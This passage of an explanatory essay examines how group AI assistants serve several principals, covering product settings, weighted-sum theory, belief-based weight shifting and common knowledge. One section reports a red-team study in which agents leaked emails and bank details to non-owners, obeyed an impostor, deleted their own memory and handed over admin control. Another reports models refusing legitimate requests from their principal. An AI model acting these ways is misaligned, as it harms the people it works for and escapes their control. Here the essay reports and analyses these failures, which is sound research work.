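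If a channel has access to a code repository, a member who can't open the repository directly can ask Claude to read it. Anthropic says administrators can limit a channel's access to what its least-privileged member should reach. But that limit depends on who the members are, so someone may have to revise it when a junior colleague joins.

In that June 2026 post, Anthropic also wrote that channels involved no personal credentials, so a shared channel could never give access to someone's private documents. This is no longer accurate. According to Anthropic's later documentation, Claude can use a member's personal connectors (links to services such as email or a calendar that people add to their own accounts) in a channel. Claude asks the member's permission first, though members can save their answer for future tasks. It uses the connectors only for that member's own requests, and never for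 scheduled work.

The change affects both what the assistant can read and who can direct it. In an ordinary task, Anthropic lets anyone in the channel steer by replying in the thread. If Ana asks for a list of open launch issues, Ben can add "leave out the design ones" and Claude should do so. But if Ana asks Claude to find a free hour in her own calendar, Anthropic designs it to treat Ben's replies as information about the task, not as instructions. Control can therefore differ from one thread to the next even when nobody joins or leaves the channel. This is the intended behaviour, and Anthropic gives no figures for how reliably Claude follows it.

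Claude Tag has more explicit rules for changing membership than the other two products. By default, Anthropic turns Claude off in any channel that includes a guest, a Slack user with limited access such as a contractor. An organisation can instead let Claude answer with only the tools, instructions and notes attached to that channel. If a guest joins during a conversation, the next message from a workspace member restarts the conversation with this reduced access. In single-workspace channels, Claude posts a notice when the first guest joins and when the last one leaves, so members can tell why its answers have changed.

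Under this reduced access, guests can make requests and change the channel's notes, but they can't stop a task or approve a request to use a tool. Some employees have less influence than these guests, because an organisation on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can restrict Claude to certain roles. Claude then receives replies from excluded members only as background, not as instructions.

Anthropic organises Claude's memory by channel rather than by person, and anyone in the channel can read or change it. If Ana has Claude record that launches should happen on Mondays, a later member may find this stated as the channel's custom. After Ana left, someone would have to notice the note and correct it. An assistant that recorded whose preference it was could at least ask whether it still applied.

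The organisation also has a say because it pays for the work. According to Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?*, channel work is billed to the organisation, owners can cap the spending, and Claude declines work that would exceed a cap. In the launch example, a cap could stop a comparison of dates that all three colleagues want. The organisation would then affect the result by limiting which actions are permitted, even though nobody has assigned it a utility for Monday or Friday.

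OpenAI took a third approach in ChatGPT's group chats, introduced in November 2025. It kept each user's personal memory out of the group and created no new memories from the conversation. This prevented ChatGPT from disclosing what it remembered about one member to the others, but Ana had to repeat any relevant preference she had already told it in private. Replies counted towards the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was answering. If anyone in the chat was under 18, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everyone.

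OpenAI has since begun to withdraw group chats. According to its article *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody could create or join one after 9 July 2026. Existing chats are read-only in the United Kingdom, but people elsewhere can keep sending messages for now. OpenAI says it is retiring the feature to simplify the product, so the retirement is not evidence that keeping personal memory out of group chats was a mistake.

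| | Copilot in Teams | Claude Tag | ChatGPT group chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information it can use | The prompter's | The channel's, plus the prompter's own connectors with permission | No personal memory |
| Who can direct it | Members with a licence | Anyone in the channel by default, but only the requester when personal connectors are in use | Members of the chat |
| What an arrival changes | The newcomer can read earlier prompts and answers | A guest turns it off or reduces its access | Nobody new can join |
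| Status | Public preview in July 2026 | Public beta | Retirement under way since July 2026 |

These settings control information and instructions. They don't say how much Ana's preference for Monday should count against Ben's for Friday.

### Serving prompters in turn

An assistant that does whatever each prompter asks has a new principal with every message. Suppose Ana asks it to schedule a long planning session in Ben's only free morning. She gains 3 from this and he loses 10. An hour later, Ben asks it to schedule a session in Ana's free morning, with the same gain for him and loss for her.

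| What the assistant has done | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Served Ana | 3 | −10 |
| Served Ana, then Ben | −7 | −7 |

Ana and Ben each end up 7 points worse off than if the assistant had done nothing. Yet when Ana asks, serving her and refusing her are both Pareto-optimal, because she prefers to be served and Ben prefers that she be refused. The same is true when Ben asks. The loss appears only when the two decisions are considered together, so a designer who checked each reply separately would miss it.

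With fixed weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, the assistant serves Ana only if $3w_A \geq 10w_B$, and serves Ben only if $3w_B \geq 10w_A$. Serving both would require each person's weight to be at least 10/3 times the other's, which is impossible with positive weights. The assistant went wrong by giving all the weight to whoever spoke last. It used two different sets of weights in one course of action, and the weighted-sum theorem gives no guarantee for that.

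The damage grows with the size of the group. If each of $n$ members makes one such request, and each request adds 3 to the requester's total and subtracts 10 from every other member's, everyone ends up with $3 - 10(n-1)$, which is −17 for three colleagues.

Serving each prompter works well when requests have small side effects. If Ana and Ben each made one request that gave the prompter 3 points and took only 1 from the other person, both would end up 2 points better off. Most requests in a group chat, such as for a summary or a translation, are probably this harmless. Ana might also hold back if she expected Ben to answer with a request of his own. But she may not know that it was his only free morning, which is visible to an assistant that can read both calendars.

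The assistant could avoid the loss in several ways, each with a drawback. If it weights Ana and Ben equally, it refuses both requests, but it has to estimate how much each person would gain or lose. If it always ranks Ana above Ben, it serves only her, which is Pareto-optimal but leaves Ben at −10. It could also ask for consent from the person who would lose from each request. Ben would refuse Ana's request, Ana would then refuse his, and both would stay at 0. This veto requires no numerical estimates, but it would also let Ben block a request from which Ana gains 10 and he loses 1, unless she offered him something in return.

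Copilot asks the prompter whether to share an answer, and Claude Tag asks the requester whether it may use their connectors. These approval steps protect the person who asked, but neither requires the assistant to ask Ben whether he minds losing his morning.

### People who are only on the record

Meeting notetakers are programs that join a call, transcribe it and send out a summary. One attendee typically brings the notetaker. That person is its principal, although it records everyone on the call.

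That principal can leave before the assistant does. Angelo (2026), in *A senior comms exec says your AI notetaker could be your company’s biggest liability*, says that a notetaker may stay on a call after the employee who deployed it has left, and the remaining colleagues may not realise it is still recording. He also quotes Arielle Patrick, an adviser to companies, who says that clients have lost legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court, because a notetaker sent notes of a confidential meeting to a group that didn't include a lawyer. Her account comes from her own clients and doesn't show how often this happens.

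The best-known lawsuit about consent to these recordings is against Otter.ai, a notetaking company. In August 2025, Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California. He alleged that Otter's notetaker had recorded him in a meeting without his consent and that the company used such recordings to train its software. These are allegations, but they illustrate the difficulty, which is that only the account holder had agreed to the company's terms.

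Whether a recording is legal also depends on who is on the call at a given moment, so consent given at the start may not cover the whole meeting. United States federal law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents, while California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. Under a rule like California's, permission from Ana, Ben and Chen isn't enough once Dana joins. Under a one-party rule, Ana's consent may be enough while she is on the call, but if she leaves and the notetaker stays, perhaps nobody still talking has consented.

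Written conversations raise a similar but less publicised problem. Anthropic keeps transcripts of Claude Tag's sessions, which can include messages from other people in the conversation, including guests, and holds them as the customer organisation's data. Deleting a message in Slack doesn't remove it from a transcript that already contains it. The messages of a contractor who spent one week in a channel may therefore stay in the transcript long after the contractor leaves, and the contractor has no say over how long the organisation keeps it.

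### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

A correct list of principals doesn't help if the assistant can't tell who is on it, or serves people who aren't. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in a live setting. They set up six agents (language models that can act through software tools) and gave them email accounts, a group messaging service, lasting memory and control of their own computers. Each agent had an owner. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, many of them trying to make the agents fail.

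The agents complied with most requests from non-owners that didn't look openly harmful. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 email records, mostly unrelated to that person, and then the text of nine emails. Another disclosed its owner's bank account number and other private details. A third disabled its own email program to protect a non-owner's secret, but the secret was still in the mailbox, and the owner had to set the program up again.

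Agents also misidentified their owners. One agent recognised an impostor in one conversation but accepted the same person as its owner in another. It then deleted the files holding its memory and instructions and gave the impostor administrative control.

Two agents did correctly reject an email from someone who falsely claimed to be their owner and said that the owner's usual accounts had been stolen. But they confirmed their judgement by messaging one of the accounts that had supposedly been stolen. If the story had been true, the thief could have told them the email was fake, and the real owner would have had no way to regain control.

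These cases include two problems. Better identity checks would help an agent that mistakes a stranger for its owner, but not one that knows it is talking to a stranger and hands over the emails anyway. The second agent needs some representation of whom it serves and what it owes to everyone else, which Shapira and colleagues call a stakeholder model. Without one, they argue, agents tend to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". This resembles the prompter problem, except that the latest speaker may not be a principal.

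The study shows that such failures can happen but does not estimate how often. Shapira and colleagues say they looked for individual counterexamples and the system was at an early stage of development. The agents also had far more freedom than an office assistant normally gets, including the ability to rewrite their own instructions. With narrower access, the same confusion about whom to obey would do less damage.

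### Loyalty to one principal among others

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, measured a related skill more systematically. In their benchmark, an agent acts for one principal while talking to a counterparty, someone whose interests may conflict with the principal's. For example, it sells a used car for an owner who is asking \$15,000 and would accept \$12,000. The agent fails if it reveals the minimum or the owner's eagerness to sell, gives way under pressure, or refuses the owner's reasonable requests.

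Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 such situations, with and without instructions about loyalty. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of cases, three failed in at least 53.6%, and one fell in between. The table shows how the better and worse groups failed, first on these situations and then on 24 more that they wrote later as a check.

| Failure | Better group | Worse group | Better group, new situations | Worse group, new situations |
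|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused a legitimate request | 14% | 67% | 9% | 82% |
| Revealed something private | 12% | 3% | 18% | 1% |

The worse group of models rarely betrayed the principal's secrets. They failed because they refused to help, which would have improved their scores on a test that measured only leaks. Li and Shi deliberately included many cooperative requests in the original set, so refusals count for more in that set. But the gap between the groups was even wider on the new situations, which were balanced across the types of failure.

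Li and Shi also tried two remedies, a fixed set of seven rules in the prompt and extra training for smaller models. Both changed the balance between leaking and refusing, but neither achieved low rates of both. They take this as evidence of a structural limit, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a few methods, especially as GLM-5.3 combined high privacy with high usefulness in the access tests by Yang and colleagues. However, those tests gave the model an explicit list of authorised people, and deciding what to withhold in a negotiation is harder. Li's employer is also relevant, because Pine AI sells agents that negotiate bills and complaints by phone.

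This kind of loyalty suits an agent that Ana sends to bargain with a supplier. In the launch channel, it could make things worse, because Ben is a principal too. An assistant perfectly loyal to each prompter would serve Ana's request and then Ben's, leaving both at −7. The roles in Li and Shi's situations also stay fixed. An office assistant, however, might guard Ana's plans from Ben's questions in the morning and help them agree on a date in the afternoon.

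## When principals hold different beliefs

Even when a group has settled who its principals are and how much each one counts, its members may expect different things to happen. Ana may put the chance of a server failure on launch day at 5% while Ben puts it at 40%. The result that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights assumes that the principals share probabilities. Critch and Russell prove that when they don't, a Pareto-optimal assistant must judge each person's expected utility by that person's own beliefs and shift weight over time towards the people whose beliefs better predicted what it observes.

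### Why the weights shift

Suppose the assistant makes one observation, $o$, and then acts. Before the observation, the geometric argument for weighted sums still works, with each person's expected utility calculated from their own beliefs. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises $\sum_j w_j E_j[U_j]$ for some fixed weights $w_j$. Person $j$'s expected utility is an average over the possible observations:

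$$E_j[U_j] = \sum_o P_j(o)\,E_j[U_j \mid o].$$

The assistant can choose a different action for each observation, so it does best by maximising $\sum_j w_j P_j(o) E_j[U_j \mid o]$ for whichever $o$ occurs. After the observation, person $j$'s utility has the weight $w_j P_j(o)$, which is larger the more likely $j$ thought the observation was. If everyone has the same beliefs, $P_j(o)$ is the same for all $j$ and does not affect the choice.

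With many steps, the same reasoning gives a recursion. At step $i$, after a history $h_i$ of observations and actions, the assistant chooses a probability distribution $\alpha$ over its next actions:

$$\pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i) \in \arg\max_{\alpha} \sum_j w_j \; P_j\big(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big) \; E_j\big[U_j \mid h_i;\ \alpha,\ \pi_{>i}\big].$$

- $w_j$ is the person's starting weight, fixed when the principals adopt the policy.
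- $P_j(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))$ is the probability that the person's initial beliefs gave to everything the assistant has observed so far. The "do" means that the assistant's earlier actions count as given, so nobody gains weight by predicting what the assistant itself would do.
- $E_j[U_j \mid h_i; \alpha, \pi_{>i}]$ is the utility that the person, having updated on the history, would expect if the assistant used $\alpha$ now and followed the policy afterwards.

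The last factor depends on later choices, so the assistant solves the problem backwards from the final step.

Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that the shift resembles Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The assistant acts as if a coin toss had decided whose beliefs were true, and it tries to infer the result from the evidence. But the coin also selects a utility function, so if Ana predicts sales well, her wishes gain weight in every later decision, including those unrelated to sales.

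Small disagreements can shift the weights a lot over many events. Suppose Ana gives each of ten independent events a 60% chance, Ben gives each a 40% chance, and seven of them happen. Ana's weight relative to Ben's grows by a factor of $1.5^7/1.5^3$, or about 5. If they started with equal weights, she now has 84% of the total.

### Betting a cake

Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green.

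If the robot splits the cake, each principal gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects $0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 0 = 27$. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

The recursion produces this policy from equal starting weights. If the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and Bob's becomes $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to sum to 1.

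| Action after seeing a red cake | Alice | Bob | Score with weights still equal | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

No fixed weights give both people 27. If Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. Above 2/3, Alice always gets the whole cake, and below 1/3, Bob always gets it. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break a tie, but one of them would still never get more than half.

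The disagreement has to be fairly large to change the decision. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, a red cake would raise Alice's weight to 0.6. That is below 2/3, so the robot would still split the cake.

With more than two principals, somebody else can lose from the bet. In the launch example, suppose Ana is 90% sure that trial sign-ups will pass 1,000 this week, Ben is 90% sure that they won't, and Chen thinks both outcomes are equally likely. Sign-ups don't affect how much anyone values a date. With equal starting weights, an assistant following the theorem launches on Monday if sign-ups pass 1,000 and on Friday if they don't. The table shows each person's expected utility, calculated from their own beliefs.

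| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Wednesday | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 |
| Monday or Friday, depending on sign-ups | 9.2 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 22.8 |

The policy is Pareto-optimal, but Chen would be better off with Wednesday and has no reason to agree to the policy. Critch similarly notes that the theorem doesn't require each person to get at least as much as they would without an agreement.

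### Keeping the bargain

If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would rather split it. Alice would lose 10 from a split, so giving her the whole cake is still Pareto-optimal. She has no reason to renegotiate, but Bob does, and the gain from the bet depends on whether he can undo it. Critch and Russell say that such bargains could help only if the principals stay willing to uphold them afterwards. They leave to future work the case where people keep some control over the assistant.

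People in a group chat usually keep control and haven't committed to anything. If Bob loses the bet, he can write "let's just split it", and an assistant that weighed the two of them equally from scratch would agree. If the loser can get a split with probability $q$, the bet is worth $27 - 7q$ to each of them beforehand. An ordinary split is worth 20 to each, so the bet is better unless the loser can always undo it. An agreement on a launch date is even harder to protect, since Ben could refuse to run the press campaign on a date he dislikes.

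The policy also requires honest reports of beliefs. Critch lists this as an unsolved problem, and the cake example shows how large the incentive to misreport can be. Suppose Alice, still 90% sure of red, tells the robot that she is only 50% sure. After a red cake she has 0.83 of the weight and gets all of it. After a green cake she has 0.36, just enough for a split. By her real beliefs she now expects 29, up from 27 with an honest report, while Bob expects 18, less than he would get from an even split.

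### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both want the bet, but only because each thinks the other is wrong. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity (*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, 2015). In his example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end the old way of life and would welcome that. The other group wants the bridge for convenience and expects the old way of life to survive. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't cite their agreement as a reason to fund the bridge, because the two groups' reasons conflict.

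Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of a duel. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, so he prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Both may think so, but their true chances can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is wrong. Gilboa and colleagues would therefore have the group follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the probabilities involved. They prove that if a group follows this rule and maximises expected utility, its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted combination of theirs.

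An assistant built this way would split the cake if it weighted the two utilities equally, because the split has a total utility of 40 and the bet has a total of 30, whatever the chance of red. Its weights would also stay fixed after the observation. However, Alice and Bob would each have preferred the bet to the split, given their own beliefs. Earlier impossibility results, which Mongin discusses, show that a group can't generally respect every unanimous preference and also act on a single set of probabilities and utilities, unless it adopts one member's probabilities or utilities. Critch and Russell keep the requirement to respect unanimous preferences, while Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to some of them.

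Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) later proposed a weaker restriction in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They accept a change that everyone affected prefers if they would all still prefer it under some single belief. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would prefer it only if the chance of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3. Gilboa et al. prove that pure bets over money always fail if nobody's wealth was at risk to begin with and nobody likes risk for its own sake.

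Other deals between people who disagree can pass. In one of their examples, an inventor who is 90% sure that her company will succeed sells half the profit to an investor who puts the chance at 30%. The inventor wants to share the risk, and both would accept the deal at either probability, so its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

This test suits a group assistant because it requires people's utilities and consent, but not their actual beliefs. Its weakness is that the result depends on which possibilities the designer lists. As Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge, the bet would pass if the designer added an outlandish possibility in which it makes everyone extremely happy, even if everyone gave that possibility zero probability.

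*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2012) avoids this weakness by using people's actual beliefs. In its example, two economists bet \$100 on a pillow's filling, each 90% sure of being right. To settle the bet they must cut the pillow open, and they share the \$50 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain \$55, but together they are certain to lose \$50. In the 2014 version, an outcome counts as inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the people's beliefs. The cake bet is inefficient by this standard because, for any chance of red from 10% to 90%, a suitable random draw between splitting the cake and giving it all to one person would be better for both.

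One could reasonably reply that Alice and Bob own the cake and may bet it if they like. The criticisms concern what a planner should approve, whereas Critch and Russell study what principals would accept when deciding whether to share an assistant. The 2004 paper partly accepts this reply, since it argues only that society can't justify the duel by pointing to the agreement, not that the duel should be forbidden. The 2013 paper's main concern is institutions that bet with other people's money.

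Mongin's objection may also rule out too much. He applies it even when everyone knows what the bridge will do, if one group welcomes an effect that the other regrets. Many ordinary compromises are like this. For example, Ana and Ben might both accept Wednesday even though she is pleased and he is disappointed that it shortens the press campaign. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler draw a more useful distinction between tastes, which can't be mistaken, and beliefs, at least one of which must be mistaken when they conflict.

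These arguments support a group assistant settling a bet that its principals have knowingly made. They give it much less reason to construct a bet from disagreements it noticed in a chat, particularly when the stake is a company's launch date or when someone like Chen would bear the loss.

### Whether talking removes the disagreement

People who disagree about facts can compare their evidence. Two people have a common prior if they started from the same probabilities before either saw any evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have a common prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. With a common prior, Bob's different opinion can only come from evidence that Alice lacks, so his opinion is evidence for her.

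The cake bet can disappear for this reason. Suppose Alice and Bob both started out thinking red and green equally likely. Each then received an independent clue that was nine times as likely if the cake was one colour as if it was the other. Alice's clue pointed to red and Bob's to green. Once they compare clues, both return to 50%. Each now expects 15 from the bet and 20 from a split, so both prefer to split.

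If they instead had no clues and started with different expectations, neither would learn anything from the other. They would stay at 90%, and the theorem about shifting weights would apply. An assistant that heard only the two percentages couldn't distinguish these cases, so it should ask people for their reasons before it treats a disagreement as lasting.

Averaging opinions is a poor substitute for sharing evidence. Mongin describes an urn with only a few white balls, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the two drew an even number of white balls in total. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the total is even only if the other ball was white too. If both answer 10%, the average is 10%, but the observer can work out that both balls were white and the total is certainly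 even. The two people will also realise this once they hear each other's answers.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection to the rule in Gilboa and colleagues' 2004 paper. Even when people agree on the probabilities, the rule can make a group follow a shared preference that everyone would give up if they pooled their private information.

Aumann's theorem doesn't guarantee that a short conversation will be enough. Mongin conjectures that no fixed number of rounds of exchanging probabilities is always enough to make a unanimous judgement safe to follow. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler observe that very different beliefs persist in financial markets despite the theorem. They suggest that people may have different priors, or may share a prior but not know how others reached their views.

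Shifting weights can also discourage people from sharing evidence. Suppose Bob has secretly seen that the cake is green. If he says nothing, he wins the bet and gets 30, but if he tells Alice beforehand, they split the cake and he gets 20. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that beliefs are common knowledge. Critch suggests that a better model might let Alice offer Bob more weight in return for what he knows. In an office, where colleagues depend on hearing about problems early, the harm from rewarding silence could outweigh the benefit of the bets.

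### What the assistant would have to record

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI don't describe any setting in their group assistants that gives each member a weight and raises it after a good forecast. A model might still informally defer to whoever was right last time, but that wouldn't implement the theorem, in which the principals adopt the policy before the observations and the weights follow an exact formula.

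To apply the formula, an assistant would need everyone's utilities on a common scale and an agreed set of starting weights. Before each relevant observation, it would record the probability each person gave to each possible outcome. Afterward, it would multiply each person's weight by the probability they had given to the outcome that occurred. It would also need a log of its own actions, because people's forecasts may depend on them. If Ana predicts 1,000 sign-ups on the assumption that the assistant will send a reminder, the assistant shouldn't hold the forecast against her if it never sends one.

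People rarely state their priors in a group chat. They write "should be fine" instead of giving a percentage, and Chen may give no forecast at all. If Ben casually writes "no chance" and the assistant records 0%, his weight falls to zero when the event happens and never recovers, because every later update multiplies zero. A designer could set a minimum probability, but if Ben really meant 0%, the policy might no longer be Pareto-optimal by his own beliefs. Critch leaves open how a machine should learn people's priors.

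An explicit bet needs a much shorter record: the event, what the assistant will do in each case, and who agreed. For the bet on sign-ups, the people who agreed would have to include Chen.

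## What group members know about each other and the assistant

The bet on sign-ups counts as an agreement only if Ana and Ben each know what the assistant will do in either case and that the other has agreed. Critch and Russell's model makes the stronger assumption that the principals have common knowledge of the policy they choose and, when they create the assistant, "common knowledge of one another's current beliefs". People in a group chat rarely have either kind of common knowledge. Some haven't read the thread, some have discussed it in private, and nobody can see everything the assistant has told the others.

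### Private, mutual and common knowledge

Suppose the assistant discovers that the payment page fails on phones. If it tells only Ana, she has private knowledge. If it sends the same message to Ana, Ben and Chen separately, they have mutual knowledge, which means each of them knows. But each may think that the other two don't, so at the next meeting all three could go on defending Wednesday while waiting for a good moment to tell the others. If the assistant announces the fault aloud with everyone in the room, the fault becomes common knowledge.

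According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis saw the endless levels of common knowledge as consequences of a public event, so nobody has to think through them all. If everyone hears an announcement, and can tell that the others heard it and will draw the same conclusion, the higher levels follow. Philosophers still dispute whether people ever have common knowledge in the strict sense, because nobody can be certain how an event seemed to someone else.

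An announcement can change what people do even if they already knew everything in it. In a two-diner version of one of the encyclopedia's examples, both diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until whoever is messy has wiped their face. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons, "If my face were clean, the other diner would have known at once that the sauce was theirs and wiped it off," so both wipe their faces at the second ring. Before the announcement, each knew that somebody was messy, but neither knew that the other knew. A group assistant can therefore lead people to discover something new, including something private, even when it posts only facts they already know.

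### What the theorem needs and what an agreement needs

Critch and Russell's definition of a Pareto-optimal policy and their proof of the theorem on shifting weights do not depend on what Ana knows about Ben. The theorem would hold even if the principals had never heard of one another, and an outsider who knew their beliefs and utilities could check it.

Common knowledge matters for the further claim that people would knowingly agree to such a policy. In the earlier bet, leaving out Chen, the launch is on Monday if sign-ups pass 1,000 and on Friday if they don't. Ana prefers the bet to a Wednesday launch if she puts the chance of passing 1,000 above 5/8, and Ben prefers it if he puts the chance below 4/9. If Ana doesn't know Ben's estimate, she learns from his "yes" that it is below 4/9. She may then wonder what he has seen, and withdraw. If she stays in, Ben learns that his acceptance didn't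 put her off, and he may begin to have doubts too. When their beliefs are already common knowledge, neither learns anything from the other's acceptance, so the agreement is stable.

Knowing the assistant's policy is an even harder condition to meet. The principals in the formal model know what the assistant will do after every possible history. Nobody, including the company that trained it, knows this about a language model. Ana and Ben can agree on a written rule, such as the bet, and test whether the assistant follows it, but their agreement doesn't cover the rest of its behaviour, such as whose arguments it puts first in a summary.

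Critch and Russell leave for future work how to help people reach common knowledge or remove the need for it. Game theorists had already studied how well people can coordinate without common knowledge.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that a long exchange of confirmations can fail to replace common knowledge. In an office version of the game, Ana controls the software release and Ben controls the press announcement. Each must decide separately whether to go ahead or hold, and the right choice depends on whether a fix is ready.

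| | Fix not ready (51%) | Fix ready (49%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both go | 0 each | 2 each |
| Only one goes | −4 for the one who goes, 0 for the other | −4 for the one who goes, 0 for the other |

Only Ana can see whether the fix is ready. If it is, her computer emails Ben, his computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops.

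1. If the fix isn't ready, Ana holds, because going could cost her 4 and can't gain her anything.
2. If Ben receives nothing, the chance that the fix isn't ready is about 99%, so he holds too.
3. Suppose the fix is ready but Ana gets no confirmation. Either her message got lost, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and Ben's reply got lost, with probability $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$. It is therefore slightly more likely than not that Ben heard nothing and will hold. Going is worth at most $0.4975 \times 2 - 0.5025 \times 4 \approx -1.02$ to Ana, and holding is worth 0, so she holds.
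4. Suppose Ben receives the first message but no answer to his confirmation. By the same arithmetic, it is slightly more likely than not that his confirmation got lost. Ana is then in the situation described in step 3 and will hold, so Ben holds.

The same reasoning applies after any finite number of messages. Even after 17 confirmations, Ana and Ben both hold, as they would if they had never communicated. If it were common knowledge that the fix was ready, both could go and get 2 each. Rubinstein noted that his result conflicts with what we would expect people to do.

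The result depends on how much a person loses by going alone. If $q$ is the probability that Ben goes, Ana gains from going only if $2q - 4(1-q) > 0$, or $q > 2/3$. Without a confirmation, her estimate of $q$ is slightly less than 1/2. If she lost 1 instead of 4 by going alone, any $q$ above 1/3 would be enough, and both could go whenever the first message arrived. Uncertainty about who has read what is therefore much more serious for a press release, which nobody can take back, than for a lunch.

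The paradox also depends on Ana and Ben having common knowledge that they are both rational. The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that this assumption is false outside the models and that the paradox disappears without it. For example, if Ana thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that Ben will simply go once he hears that the fix is ready, she should go as soon as his first confirmation arrives.

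### When strong beliefs are enough

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced knowledge with probability. A fact is common $p$-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least $p$, everyone believes with probability at least $p$ that everyone does, and so on. Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, gives an equivalent test without the endless list. It requires an event that implies the fact and that everyone believes with probability at least $p$ whenever it happens.

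Their result applies to any outcome in which each person would do worse by deviating alone, such as both going when the fix is ready. If the situation is almost certain to be common $p$-belief for a $p$ close to 1, there is an equilibrium that almost always produces this outcome. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which nobody gains by changing only their own. For Ana and Ben, $p = 2/3$ is high enough, because each is willing to go if the other goes with at least that probability.

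The confirmations prevent them from reaching this level. However many arrive, the last person to send one thinks it slightly more likely than not that it got lost. Suppose they switch off the replies, so that Ana's computer sends only one message. Ana then expects no confirmation, so not getting one doesn't make her doubt that the message arrived. When the fix is ready, she is 99% sure that Ben has the message, and if he has it, he is certain that the fix is ready. That makes the fact common 99%-belief, and both can go.

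Even with the replies switched on, a plan can work if people commit to it beforehand. Suppose Ana promises to go whenever the fix is ready, and Ben promises to go if he receives the first message. Before the exchange starts, Ana expects to gain only about 0.01 by planning to break her promise, because confirmations rarely go missing. But if one does, she can gain about 1 by holding. Monderer and Samet distinguish these two cases. The plan is nearly an equilibrium when Ana judges it before the exchange, but not when she judges it after a confirmation has failed to arrive.

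A group assistant can inform both people itself. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. The limit on the failure rate depends on the payoffs. With Ana and Ben's payoffs and independent failures, it is one message in three.

| Arrangement, with 1% of messages lost | Best average result for Ana | Best average result for Ben |
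|---|---|---|
| No messages | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Automatic confirmations without end | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| One message from Ana, no reply | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| The assistant messages both of them | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| The assistant sees the fix and controls both the release and the announcement | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The third and fourth arrangements make coordination possible but don't guarantee it. Out of caution, Ana and Ben could both hold, and neither would then gain by going alone. In the last arrangement, neither has to guess what the other will do. They have to hand over control, but the assistant can collect their approvals and act only when it has both, so neither risks acting alone. This gives an assistant that can act for a group a considerable advantage over one that can only pass on messages.

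### Unread posts and side threads

A message in a shared channel comes close to a public announcement if people read it. It can't create strict common knowledge, because people read it at different times and nobody knows exactly when the others have seen it. Computer scientists have proved this for networks where messages can take any amount of time to arrive. But the message may still create a strong enough common belief.

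Suppose each member of a channel has an independent 90% chance of reading a post before the deadline, and a plan with Ana and Ben's payoffs works only if everyone goes. In a channel with $n$ members, someone who has read the post can be $0.9^{n-1}$ confident that all the others have too. This is 81% for three people, 73% for four and 66% for five. The plan requires confidence of 2/3, so the same post can support it in a group of four but not in a group of five. An assistant that needs five people to act together should therefore do more than post once, for instance by raising the matter in a meeting they all attend.

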